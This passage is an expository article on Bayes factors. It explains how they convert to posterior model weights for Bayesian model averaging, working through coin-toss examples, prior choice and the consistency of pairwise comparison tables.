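# Bayes Factors as Weights for Combining Models and Forecasters

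## Models, marginal likelihoods and Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predicted the same data. It is the probability one model assigned to the data divided by the probability the other assigned. Statisticians use Bayes factors to weigh the evidence between rival theories and, when no single model can be fully trusted, to decide how much each should count in a combined prediction. The same calculation works for human forecasters who state probabilities, because each has in effect supplied a model.

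Harold Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor method in a 1935 paper and then in his book *Theory of Probability*. In their widely cited review *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) trace the name to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with developing the same method independently at about the same time.

### Three models of a coin

In statistics, a model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible data set, with the probabilities summing to one. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter (MacKay, 2003), builds such a rule from two parts. The first gives the probabilities of the data for each possible value of the model's unknown parameters. The second is the prior, a distribution over those values that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive.

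The prior is part of the model. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) illustrate this in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* with the hypothesis that a coin favours heads. A coin can favour heads slightly or heavily, and each degree of bias implies different probabilities for a run of tosses. The hypothesis therefore gives no definite probability to any result, and cannot be scored, until a prior assigns weights to the possible degrees of bias.

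Suppose, then, that someone tosses a coin ten times, writes down the tosses in order, and gets seven heads and three tails. Three models compete:

- Model A fixes the chance of heads at 0.5.
- Model B fixes it at 0.7.
- Model C leaves the chance unknown, with a uniform prior: every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand.

In all three, the tosses are independent once the chance of heads is fixed.

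Under A and B, the probability of the recorded sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tosses. Model A assigns 0.5 to each of the ten tosses, so the sequence has probability 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.000977. Model B assigns 0.7 to each of the seven heads and 0.3 to each of the three tails, which gives 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.002224.

Model C takes one more step. If the chance of heads were some known value θ, the sequence would have probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Since C leaves θ open, its probability for the sequence is the average of that expression over the prior. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood, and the general formula for data D and a model M is

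$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta .$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the possible values of the parameter, with each value weighted by the prior. For a model with no unknown parameters, such as A or B, it is just the probability of the data. MacKay and some other authors call the marginal likelihood the evidence.

The average for C is easy to do by hand, near enough:

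| Chance of heads θ | Probability of the ten tosses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.000007 |
| 0.3 | 0.000075 |
| 0.4 | 0.000354 |
| 0.5 | 0.000977 |
| 0.6 | 0.001792 |
| 0.7 | 0.002224 |
| 0.8 | 0.001678 |
| 0.9 | 0.000478 |

The end values 0 and 1 contribute zero to the sum because a coin that always lands the same way cannot produce both heads and tails. Summing the column and multiplying by the spacing of 0.1 gives 0.000758. The exact integral, 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1320, rounds to the same figure.

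### Why the most flexible model scores lowest

Model C can fit any coin, and with θ at 0.7 it fits these tosses exactly as well as B does. Its marginal likelihood is still the lowest of the three because it is an average over all values of θ, and values that fit badly make up a large part of the range. The table shows that values below 0.4 cover two fifths of the range but contribute only about 3 per cent of the total.

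Rouder and Morey (2019), in *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, use the same seven heads in ten tosses with their students, and consider how probable each possible result is. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from none to ten has the same probability, 1/11. (Seven heads can fall in 120 different orders, and 1/11 divided by 120 is again 0.000758.) C's probabilities must sum to one, so it scored low on the actual tosses because it had spread its probability over results that did not happen. Had the coin landed heads all ten times, C would have scored well above the other models, with 0.091 against 0.028 for B and 0.001 for A.

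MacKay quantifies the loss by splitting the marginal likelihood into two factors. The first is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter value. He calls the second the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. For model C, the first factor is 0.002224 and the Occam factor is 0.34, so about a third of the prior range remained plausible given the data.

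The effect can be far larger. MacKay compares two theories of the number sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is that each number adds a fixed whole number to the last, and the other is that a cubic formula with fractional coefficients generates the sequence. Both can reproduce the four numbers perfectly. With priors that let the whole numbers range from −50 to 50, and the fractions have numerators in that range and denominators up to 50, the marginal likelihoods are 0.0001 and 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The ratio is about forty million to one in favour of addition, even with no prior preference for the simpler theory.

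The marginal likelihood penalizes a model for spreading out its predictions, and that spread depends on the prior as much as on the number of parameters. If model C's uniform prior is confined to chances above one half, the model still has one unknown parameter, but its marginal likelihood rises to 0.001344, which is better than A's. Some statisticians consider this sensitivity to the prior a serious weakness. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, point out that it does not fade with more data in the way it usually does for parameter estimates, so two priors can lead to nearly the same estimate and still give very different marginal likelihoods. Morey and colleagues reply that a model's prior affects the comparison only through the model's predictions, and that predictions are what one ought to compare. That seems right, but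 the analyst still has to choose a prior that someone would defend.

### Bayes factors and odds

Write $B_{ij}$ for the Bayes factor of model i against model j:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{p(D \mid M_i)}{p(D \mid M_j)} .$$

The coin gives

- $B_{BA}$ = 0.002224/0.000977 = 2.28
- $B_{CA}$ = 0.000758/0.000977 = 0.78
- $B_{BC}$ = 0.002224/0.000758 = 2.94

(The ratios come from the unrounded marginal likelihoods.) A value above one means that the model named first gave the data a higher probability. Model B gave the ten tosses 2.28 times the probability that A did, and C gave them 0.78 times the probability that A did. Ten tosses provide little evidence for choosing between these models. On the rough scale that Kass and Raftery suggest, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and above 150 is very strong.

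Bayes' theorem connects these ratios to belief. It gives the probability of a model after the data as

$$p(M_i \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_i)\, p(M_i)}{p(D)} ,$$

where $p(M_i)$ is the model's prior weight, its probability before the data, and the left side is its posterior weight. The term $p(D)$ is the overall probability of the data across all the candidates, and it is the same for every model. Divide the equation for model i by the equation for model j and it cancels:

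$$\frac{p(M_i \mid D)}{p(M_j \mid D)} = B_{ij} \times \frac{p(M_i)}{p(M_j)} .$$

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. Odds are a ratio of two probabilities, and the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. Someone who thinks most coins are fair might start out believing that A is nine times as probable as B. The prior odds of B against A are then 1/9, and the posterior odds are 2.28/9 = 0.25. If A and B are the only candidates, B's probability rises from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the coin is still more likely to be fair.

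People often confuse the Bayes factor with the posterior odds, but the two are equal only when the prior odds are one. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the misuse of the Bayes factor in applied research*, illustrate this with a real comparison of American undergraduates and Western adults on a questionnaire about vulnerability to depression. The Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of no difference between the groups. A reader with no initial preference should now give "no difference" a probability of 79 per cent. A reader who began 80 per cent sure that there was a difference should still lean towards one, at 52 per cent. Tendeiro et al. also reviewed 167 psychology articles that used Bayes factors and found several kinds of misconception, much as earlier reviews had found with p-values.

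### Predicting one toss at a time

The marginal likelihood has another form, which matters for forecasting. Instead of scoring the ten tosses in one go, score them one by one, letting the model learn from each toss before the next. Under model C, the chance of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. If the order was heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, then C's successive probabilities for what happened were

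$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac35 \times \tfrac46 \times \tfrac57 \times \tfrac28 \times \tfrac69 \times \tfrac7{10} \times \tfrac3{11} = \tfrac1{1320} ,$$

the same 0.000758. Any other order of seven heads and three tails changes the individual fractions and leaves the product alone. Kass and Raftery draw from this a reading of the Bayes factor that does not require either model to be true: its logarithm is the difference between two running totals of predictive success.

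The step-by-step form also makes the main objection to Bayes factors easier to see. The early tosses count as much as the late ones, even though C had learned almost nothing when it predicted them. After ten tosses, C's probability of heads on an eleventh is 8/12, or 0.67, close to B's 0.7 and some way from A's 0.5, yet its marginal likelihood is lower than A's. Somebody who only wants to predict the eleventh toss may reasonably ask why C's early predictions should count against it. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) repeats this complaint, that Bayes factors measure how well a model predicts from its prior and not how well it predicts once fitted, and concludes that they remain a valid but controversial tool. MacKay contrasts them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect scores only the last step, averaged over reorderings of the data. Schad and colleagues regard both as legitimate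 tests of prediction, but the two measure different things, and the difference matters to anyone choosing weights in order to forecast.

### A comparison and nothing more

A single marginal likelihood means very little on its own. Model A's is only 0.000977, but there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, so any particular one would be improbable. If only the number of heads had been recorded, all three marginal likelihoods would be 120 times larger (0.117 for A, 0.267 for B, 0.091 for C) and the Bayes factors would be the same. The marginal likelihoods do have to be computed from the same data. Dividing C's 0.091 for the count by A's 0.000977 for the sequence would give a spurious Bayes factor of 93.

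A large Bayes factor also doesn't make the winner a good model. Suppose the only candidates had been a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and a coin with a 0.05 chance. The Bayes factor in favour of 0.1 would be 109, which is "strong" on Kass and Raftery's scale. But the fair coin would beat the 0.1 coin by more than 13,000 to one, and the Bayes factor of 109 doesn't reflect this because it compares only the two candidates.

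Bayes factors can also miss a subtler failure, one that every candidate shares. Models A, B and C each give the same probability to every ordering of seven heads and three tails, so the Bayes factors among them would be the same if all seven heads had come before the tails. Morey and colleagues make the same point with a string of strictly alternating zeros and ones. Someone who considers only independent tosses will find support for a chance of one half and miss the pattern. Schad and colleagues note that posterior weights, too, are probabilities of being true only if the true process is among the candidates. Otherwise, the Bayes factors only rank the candidates by how well they predicted the data.

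So far we have compared models in pairs, but a forecaster who wants to combine them needs one weight per model, with the weights summing to one. Software usually stops one step before calculating these weights. In *Odds and probabilities using BayesFactor*, a guide to a package for the statistical language R, Morey fits four models to response times from a puzzle experiment and gets Bayes factors of 2.89, 2.8, 11.6 and 4.24, each against the same base model. These add up to more than 21. The marginal likelihoods would be enough to determine the weights, but the ratios contain less information. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) notes that every Bayes factor can be computed from the marginal likelihoods, but the marginal likelihoods can't be recovered from the Bayes factors. How can we turn pairwise ratios into weights that sum to one?

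## From Bayes factors to weights when every model starts equal

Ratios fix the weights up to a common scale, and the requirement that the weights sum to one fixes the scale. Bayes' theorem, with the overall probability of the data written out as a sum over all the candidates, gives the posterior weight of model i as

$$p(M_i \mid D) = \frac{p(M_i)\, p(D \mid M_i)}{\sum_j p(M_j)\, p(D \mid M_j)} .$$

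Now choose one base model, against which to compare all the others, and label it 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its marginal likelihood turns every marginal likelihood into a Bayes factor:

$$w_i = \frac{p(M_i)\, B_{i0}}{\sum_j p(M_j)\, B_{j0}} .$$

If all the candidates start equal, the prior weight is the same number in every term, and it cancels:

$$w_i = \frac{B_{i0}}{\sum_j B_{j0}} .$$

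Each model's weight is then its share of the total of the Bayes factors.

Soch (2020), in *Posterior model probabilities in terms of Bayes factors*, proves the general formula with prior odds in place of prior weights, and sums over every model except the base. That is correct when the base is only a reference for comparison. When the base is itself a candidate, the sum must also include its term. With equal priors that term is 1, the Bayes factor of the base against itself, and it is easy to forget because it does not depend on the data. In Morey's puzzle experiment, adding 1 for the base to the four Bayes factors gives a total of 22.53. The four models then get weights of 0.128, 0.124, 0.515 and 0.188, and the base gets 0.044.

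The choice of base model does not affect the weights. Changing the base from model 0 to model k multiplies every Bayes factor in the formula by $B_{0k}$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. *Bayesian model averaging* (2015), a systematic review by Fragoso and Louzada, therefore simply uses model 1 as the base. But the base must give the data nonzero probability. A two-headed coin could not be the base for the ten tosses, because it rules out the three tails, and every Bayes factor against it would require dividing by zero.

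For the three coin models the arithmetic comes out as follows, with A as the base and then with C:

| Model | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor against A | Bayes factor against C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chance of heads 0.5) | 0.000977 | 1 | 1.289 | 0.247 |
| B (chance of heads 0.7) | 0.002224 | 2.277 | 2.935 | 0.562 |
| C (chance unknown) | 0.000758 | 0.776 | 1 | 0.191 |
| Total | 0.003958 | 4.053 | 5.224 | 1 |

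A reader who disagrees with the equal prior weights can change them without reanalyzing the data. Someone who gave A a prior weight of 0.9, and B and C 0.05 each, can multiply the last column by those numbers and rescale the products to sum to 1, which gives 0.855, 0.108 and 0.037.

### The argument for averaging

Weighting each model's probability of heads on the eleventh toss by the last column of the table gives

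$$0.247 \times 0.5 + 0.562 \times 0.7 + 0.191 \times 0.667 = 0.644 .$$

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging: predicting with the average of the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. The justification is the law of total probability. If a set of cases covers every possibility and no two can hold together, the probability of an event is the sum, over the cases, of the probability of the case times the probability of the event in that case. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, give the general version for a future observation y:

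$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_i p(y \mid M_i, D)\, p(M_i \mid D) .$$

A person who accepts the three weights and what each model implies for the next toss, but then gives 0.7 as the probability of a head, has stated probabilities that contradict each other. Treating the three models as a single large model also gives 0.644. Averaged over the equal prior weights, that model gives the ten tosses a probability of 0.001319 and the ten tosses followed by a head a probability of 0.000850, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.644.

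The alternative is to pick the best model and ignore the rest. Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, illustrate the problem with this using a late train. A traveller thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a slow freight train caused the delay, a 25 per cent chance that a hailstorm did and a 15 per cent chance that a serious accident did. A traveller who plans only for the freight train ignores a 40 per cent chance that the delay has a different cause, and so a different length.

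The other argument concerns scores. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Suppose someone believes heads has probability p and announces q. By their own lights, the score they should expect is

$$p \log q + (1 - p) \log (1 - q) .$$

The slope of the expected score in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, and the score falls on either side of that point. Forecasters therefore get the highest expected score by announcing the probability they believe. With p at 0.644, the expected score (in natural logarithms) is −0.651 for the average, −0.652 for C's forecast, −0.658 for B's and −0.693 for A's. With any number of possible outcomes, no other forecast can have a higher expected log score than the one the forecaster believes.

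The margins over C and B are small, and the advantage exists only in expectation under those beliefs. If the coin really has a 0.7 chance of heads, B's forecast has an expected score of −0.611 and the average one −0.618. Averaging protects against not knowing which model is right, but its forecast is slightly worse than the right model's would have been. Fragoso and Louzada, citing 1994 work by Madigan and Raftery, write that averaging has lower risk under the log score than a single model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) adds that this requires the prior to be correct. In other words, averaging is optimal over a long run of problems in which each model is true as often as its prior weight implies.

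Hinne and colleagues find the idea in work by Jevons in 1874 and Jeffreys in 1939. The *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging* in the manual for Stata, a statistics package, credits the Bayesian form to the economist Edward Leamer in 1978. It became routine only after the 1990s, when simulation methods made it feasible to explore very long lists of models.

### One true model

Both arguments assume that exactly one model on the list is true. Clyde and George describe the process the formula assumes. A model is drawn according to the prior weights, its parameters are drawn from their prior, and the data are then generated from that model. A model's posterior weight is the probability, given the data, that it was the one drawn.

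In the coin example, models A, B and C count as separate cases, even though C allows every chance of heads, including the 0.5 and 0.7 of A and B. C's uniform prior gives any single value a probability of zero, so under C the chance of heads is almost surely neither of those. But the three models don't cover every possibility, because none of them allows tosses that depend on one another, so it is still an assumption that exactly one of them is true.

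The premise that only one model can be true also explains why the weights do not settle at the best mixture, which surprises people who think of them as a portfolio. Under that premise, more data should make it clearer which model is true, and the weights should concentrate on it. With seventy heads in a hundred tosses, the same proportion as before, the weights would be 0.897 for B, 0.102 for C and 0.0002 for A. Someone who thinks every model is a partial description, each useful in its own way, would want weights that behave differently. A set of models is closed if it contains the true process and open if it does not. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues call Bayesian model averaging flawed for open sets, a claim that simulation experiments can test.

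### Copies on the list

*Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) describes equal prior weights as the common reference position. Equal weights are still an opinion about the listed models, even though they look neutral, and they depend on someone's choice of which models to list.

Suppose we add a fourth model, B′, to the coin example, with a chance of heads of 0.71. It is almost the same model as B, and its marginal likelihood, 0.002218, is almost the same too. Equal prior weights are now a quarter each, and the posterior weights are 0.360 for B, 0.359 for B′, 0.158 for A and 0.123 for C. The total weight on the idea that the coin lands heads about 70 per cent of the time rises from 0.562 to 0.719, which doubles its odds, and the forecast for the next toss rises from 0.644 to 0.668, although the data haven't changed.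 Duplicating any model raises its total weight in the same way. A list with ten copies of the fair coin, plus B and C, would give the fair coin 0.766.

Statisticians met this problem in regression, where the models are subsets of a set of predictor variables. If several predictors are nearly interchangeable, so are many of the subsets. *Model Uncertainty* notes that such clusters can accumulate too much prior probability. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) credits Edward George with first pointing out this effect, which he called dilution, in 1999. George's remedy was a dilution prior, which gives less weight to models that are similar to others. In one version, as *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes it, the analyst gives a sensible prior weight to the whole cluster and then divides it equally among the members.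 For the coin, B and B′ would each get a prior weight of one sixth, and their combined posterior weight would return to 0.562.

The remedy requires deciding what counts as close. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) lists three ways George proposed to build such a prior: from neighbourhoods in the space of models, from the correlation among the predictors, and from the pairwise distances between models. It also reports that Durlauf and colleagues avoided this decision in 2008 by spreading the prior equally over economic theories instead of over models. Dilution can also have side effects for analysts who keep every predictor whose posterior weight, summed over the models that include it, is above one half. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* finds that dilution puts a duplicated predictor at a disadvantage under that rule.

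Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, object to making close models share a weight. They reply to George that two highly correlated predictors can still affect the outcome through quite different mechanisms, in which case all four models (neither predictor, one, the other, both) are plausible in advance. This objection seems fair for rival causes but weak for models as close as 0.70 and 0.71. Models that predict alike have a Bayes factor near one, so the data can't show whether they represent different ideas, and the analyst has to decide from outside knowledge.

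The choice of prior may matter less for forecasting than the argument suggests. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher (2014) of a uniform prior, a dilution prior and a third kind of prior on the same data. Predictive performance was quite similar, but the probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model differed a great deal, as expected if near-copies of a model make nearly identical forecasts. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) suggests an alternative called stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict held-out data best and is not affected by duplicate models.

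### Very long lists

Equal weights go wrong in a different way when the list contains every combination of many variables. With k variables there are 2ᵏ subsets, and giving each subset the same weight means including each variable independently with probability 1/2. The analyst therefore unintentionally assumes that about half of the variables matter. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026) work this out in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* for a million genes that might be linked to a disease. Equal weights imply a prior probability of about 0.95 that between 499,000 and 501,000 of the genes are influential, which no geneticist believes.

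Jeffreys had suggested instead giving each number of variables the same total weight, then dividing that total equally among the subsets of that size. With three variables there are eight subsets. The empty one and the full one get a quarter each, and the other six get a twelfth each. The two priors can lead to very different conclusions. In a study of 4,088 genes that Berger and colleagues cite, Jeffreys' prior showed one gene as clearly involved, with a probability of 0.97, and gave 97 per cent of the genes probabilities below 0.005. Under the equal prior, most genes stayed near their starting probability of 0.5.

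Jeffreys' prior also has a fault, because it gives the full model the same prior probability as the empty one. In a study of infant obesity with 47 possible variables, the full model had the highest posterior weight, a result Berger and colleagues do not believe. The full and empty models each started with a prior probability of 1/48, while the 1/48 given to subsets of 23 variables was divided among about sixteen trillion models.

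Berger and colleagues therefore compare six further priors that favour smaller models. One makes the total weight for subsets of d variables proportional to 1/(d + 1). For the 47 variables, it gives the empty model a starting weight of 0.224 and the full model 0.005. Another, a version of Jeffreys' prior, never gives a larger subset more starting weight than a smaller one, but in doing so it practically rules out the largest. Berger and colleagues had hoped to recommend a single prior but concluded that they could not, because the choice depends on how strongly one wants to favour small models and on whether the list contains serious candidates or many poor ones.

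Van den Bergh and Dablander (2023) explain in *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* that the Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the same whether the researcher tests two or two thousand. Any correction for how many hypotheses are tested therefore has to go into the prior weights. The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of groups compared, and for ten groups there are already 115,975 possible patterns of equal and unequal averages.

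### Hypotheses inside other hypotheses

Even with only two or three hypotheses, it can be unclear what "equal" means. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (Mulder, 2026) uses an experiment with 152 participants on whether people think a female job applicant suffered discrimination. Feminist identification (with effect β₁) and an expectation of being stereotyped (with effect β₂) might make them more likely to think so.

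Suppose two analysts, Ann and Bob, use the same data and the same kind of Bayes factor. Ann compares three hypotheses and gives each a prior weight of 1/3: both effects are zero, β₁ > β₂ > 0, or something else. Bob compares two and gives each 1/2: both effects are zero, or at least one is not. Ann's posterior weight for β₁ > β₂ > 0 is 0.12, and Bob's for at least one nonzero effect is 0.03. The ordering implies that at least one effect is nonzero, yet it has come out four times as probable as that broader claim.

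This follows from the weight formula. Mulder's results imply Bayes factors of about 29 for no effect, 4.2 for the ordering and 0.63 for something else, all relative to the unrestricted model, in which both effects can have any value. Bob's "some effect" is the unrestricted model, so its weight is 1/(29 + 1), or 0.03. Ann's weight for the ordering is 4.2/(29 + 4.2 + 0.63), or 0.12. The unrestricted model includes the ordering but gives it only a tenth of the prior probability. Its own Bayes factor of 1 is the average of the Bayes factors for the ordering and for everything else, weighted by their prior probabilities (0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 1).

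Neither analyst has broken a rule of probability. Ann's weight for "some effect" is 0.14, more than her 0.12 for the ordering. They disagree because they started from different beliefs. Ann began with two thirds on "some effect" and a third on the ordering. Bob began with a half on "some effect", and a tenth of that, about 0.05, was on the ordering. Each had used the default setting and probably thought of it as neutral. Mulder also cites a 2005 example from Hal Stern, in which the weight of one ordering of four group averages fell from 0.80 to 0.31 as more orderings were added.

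Mulder solves this by putting one prior on the effects themselves, which determines the prior probability of every hypothesis. In the example, the prior gives a probability of one quarter each to both effects being zero, only the first being zero, only the second being zero, and neither being zero. An ordering gets whatever fraction of the last quarter lies inside it, here 0.026. He calls this the complexity-induced prior.

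| Hypothesis | Ann, a third each | Bob, a half each | Complexity-induced prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| β₁ > β₂ > 0 | 0.12 | not on the list | 0.01 |
| Some effect (includes the ordering) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Under the new prior, the first and last rows stay the same however the analyst divides up "some effect", and a hypothesis can never get more weight than one that contains it.

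With this prior, a specific prediction no longer gains an advantage over "no effect" for being specific. An ordering that covers a tenth of the possibilities can gain a Bayes factor of up to ten over the unrestricted model, but it now starts with a tenth of the weight, and the two cancel. Klugkist and colleagues raised this objection in 2005 against an earlier proposal by Stern, and Mulder himself gave it as a reason for recommending equal weights in 2014. He now suggests reporting the Bayes factors next to the posterior weights so that readers can still see the gain. His prior also doesn't entirely remove the influence of the list of models. If the analyst adds β₁ = β₂ because it seems plausible, all the weights change.

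### What equal weights have going for them

Equal prior weights keep the analyst's opinion about the models out of the published weights. The ratio of any two published weights is then the Bayes factor between those models, and readers can put in their own priors with one multiplication per model, as in the coin example. If the analyst used unequal priors, readers would first have to divide them out.

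Equal prior weights also suit the case where people most often want them, a short list of distinct theories that somebody has reasons to take seriously. If a scientist predicts an ordering from a theory, the share of the parameter space it covers is a poor guide to its plausibility, and a third may be a more reasonable prior than 0.026. Klugkist and colleagues argued that only hypotheses with a theory behind them belong on the list. Berger and colleagues found that the alternatives to equal weights disagree with one another, so anyone who drops equal weights has to defend a particular alternative. Dellaportas and colleagues propose another, which ties each model's weight to how vague its parameter prior is, because vagueness lowers the marginal likelihood.

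When the list of models is short and fixed, enough data makes the starting weights unimportant. The person who began with a weight of 0.9 on the fair coin still gave it 0.855 after seven heads in ten tosses, but would give it 0.004 after seventy in a hundred. In Mulder's second example, a survey of 1,605 Germans, the data clearly favoured the predicted ordering, which got a weight of 0.99 with equal starting weights and 0.82 with the complexity-induced prior. Data doesn't correct for near-copies on the list in the same way. Seventy heads in a hundred tosses give a Bayes factor of only 1.02 between a coin with a 0.70 chance of heads and one with 0.71, so the duplicated idea still has twice the odds it should, and only the person who drew up the list can correct that.

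## When a table of pairwise Bayes factors yields one set of weights

The weight formula needs only the Bayes factors against one base model. An analyst may instead have a Bayes factor for every pair, perhaps because a program compared the models two at a time. Such a table contains more numbers than the weights require, and the extra numbers can contradict the others. Koczkodaj, Smarzewski and Szybowski (2020), in *On orthogonal projections on the space of consistent pairwise comparisons matrices*, give a small example. Call the three items X, Y and Z. X is three times as good as Y, and Y is twice as good as Z, yet X is only five times as good as Z. If those ratios were Bayes factors, the weights would depend on the choice of base:

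| Base model | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.652 | 0.217 | 0.130 |
| Y | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Z | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The trouble is that 3 × 2 is 6 and the table has 5.

### The rule and its proof

A table of positive ratios has pairwise consistency if

$$B_{ij} \times B_{jk} = B_{ik} \quad \text{for all models } i, j, k .$$

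One set of marginal likelihoods can produce the whole table if and only if the table has this property, and the weights are then unique.

One direction takes a single line, which tomfaulkenberry (2020), in *Transitivity of Bayes Factors*, sets out for an online collection of proofs. If every entry is a ratio of marginal likelihoods, the middle one cancels:

$$\frac{p(D \mid M_i)}{p(D \mid M_j)} \times \frac{p(D \mid M_j)}{p(D \mid M_k)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_i)}{p(D \mid M_k)} .$$

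For the other direction, start with a consistent table and nothing else. Pick any model as the base, label it 0, and give each model the number $m_i = B_{i0}$. Consistency, with the base as the third model, says that $B_{ij} \times B_{j0} = B_{i0}$. Dividing by $B_{j0}$ gives

$$B_{ij} = \frac{B_{i0}}{B_{j0}} = \frac{m_i}{m_j} ,$$

so the numbers $m_i$ reproduce every entry and can serve as the marginal likelihoods.

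Suppose that a different set of numbers $n_i$ also reproduces the table. Then $n_i / n_0 = B_{i0} = m_i / m_0$, so each $n_i$ is $m_i$ times the same constant. This constant cancels when we divide by the total, so the weights are the same. Koczkodaj and colleagues prove the equivalent lemma for tables of preferences.

Setting i, j and k equal in the rule gives $B_{ii}^2 = B_{ii}$, so a model's Bayes factor against itself is 1. Setting k equal to i then gives $B_{ij} \times B_{ji} = 1$, so swapping the two models inverts the Bayes factor.

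Taking logarithms makes the rule easier to picture because it turns the products into sums. A log Bayes factor is like the difference in height between two towns. The climb from town k to town i is the climb from k to j plus the climb from j to i, and the height changes on any round trip add up to zero. If a surveyor's figures for a round trip don't add up to zero, no set of heights fits them.

### How many numbers are free

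K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but only K − 1 of the ratios are free. With ten models, 9 of the 45 ratios are free and the other 36 follow by division. To test a full table of ten models, it is enough to check the 36 triples that include a chosen base model, 0. If those are consistent, every entry equals $B_{i0}/B_{j0}$, so the other 84 triples are consistent too.

Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, study such tables in the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which people compare items two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Separate judgments rarely agree with one another, and for four items only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible tables on that scale are consistent. A single wrong entry makes an otherwise consistent table inconsistent, but the entry can be identified when there are at least four models.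 For example, a wrong ratio between models 2 and 5 breaks every triple that contains both of them and no other triple. With three models there is only one triple, so its inconsistency doesn't show which entry is wrong.

If software reports K − 1 Bayes factors against a single base model, as in Morey's puzzle experiment, and the analyst gets the rest by division, the completed table must be consistent, so passing the test provides no information. A disagreement can appear only if someone computes another pair directly or repeats the analysis with a different base.

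### What keeps real Bayes factors consistent

Bayes factors that follow the definition always yield one set of weights, because each model has the same marginal likelihood in every comparison. A table fails to do so when the value used for a model's marginal likelihood changes from one comparison to the next.

Pairwise Bayes factors can be inconsistent if they are computed from different data. Suppose the analyst compares B with A and B with C on all ten tosses, but compares A with C on only the first five, which were four heads and a tail. The Bayes factor of A against C is then 0.94 instead of 1.29. Multiplying the Bayes factor of B against A by that of A against C gives about 2.1 for B against C, while the direct comparison gives 2.94. The same mismatch in data can easily occur in regression, where software often drops any row with a missing value, so a model with income as a predictor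 may be fitted to fewer people than a model without it. It also occurs when forecasters answer different questions.

The data can also differ between comparisons in a less obvious way. Johnson (2005), in *Bayes factors based on test statistics*, proposes computing Bayes factors from standard summaries of the data, such as the t-statistic, instead of from the data themselves. This avoids much of the argument about priors. But the comparison of A with C may use one summary and the comparison of C with B another, and then the product of the two Bayes factors need not equal the Bayes factor from comparing A with B directly. Johnson calls this a serious concern but does not measure how large the violations are, and confines the paper to tests of one hypothesis against its negation, which involve no third model. Robert (2010), in *About incoherent inference*, makes a similar point about approximate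 Bayesian computation, a simulation method that also works from summaries. The comparison is sound if all the models share one summary, but inconsistent if each model has its own.

Each model's prior must also be the same in every comparison. Suppose the analyst gives model C its uniform prior when comparing it with A, but restricts that prior to chances above one half when comparing it with B, which sounds reasonable because B is about coins that favour heads. C's marginal likelihood is then 0.000758 in the first comparison and 0.001344 in the second. The table contains $B_{BA}$ = 2.28, $B_{CA}$ = 0.78 and $B_{BC}$ = 1.66, and the last two multiply to 1.28 instead of 2.28. As a result, B's weight is 0.56 with A as the base but 0.42 with C as the base.

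With automatic priors, a model's prior can change from one comparison to the next without the analyst noticing. *Robust Bayesian variable selection with sub-harmonic priors* (2010) describes a case in a regression method that Liang and colleagues published in 2008. If the base is the full model, with every predictor, the full model's prior depends on the smaller model it is compared with, and the Bayes factors are incoherent. Liang and colleagues therefore preferred the model with no predictors as the base. Several other default Bayes factors fail in related ways.

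The last requirement is that all the probabilities be on the same scale. This matters for continuous quantities, such as times or weights, for which a model supplies a probability density, a probability per unit of measurement. Suppose three people wait 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and two models compete:

- Model N has waiting times following a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 10.
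- Model L has the natural logarithm of the waiting time following a normal distribution with mean log 20 and standard deviation 0.5.

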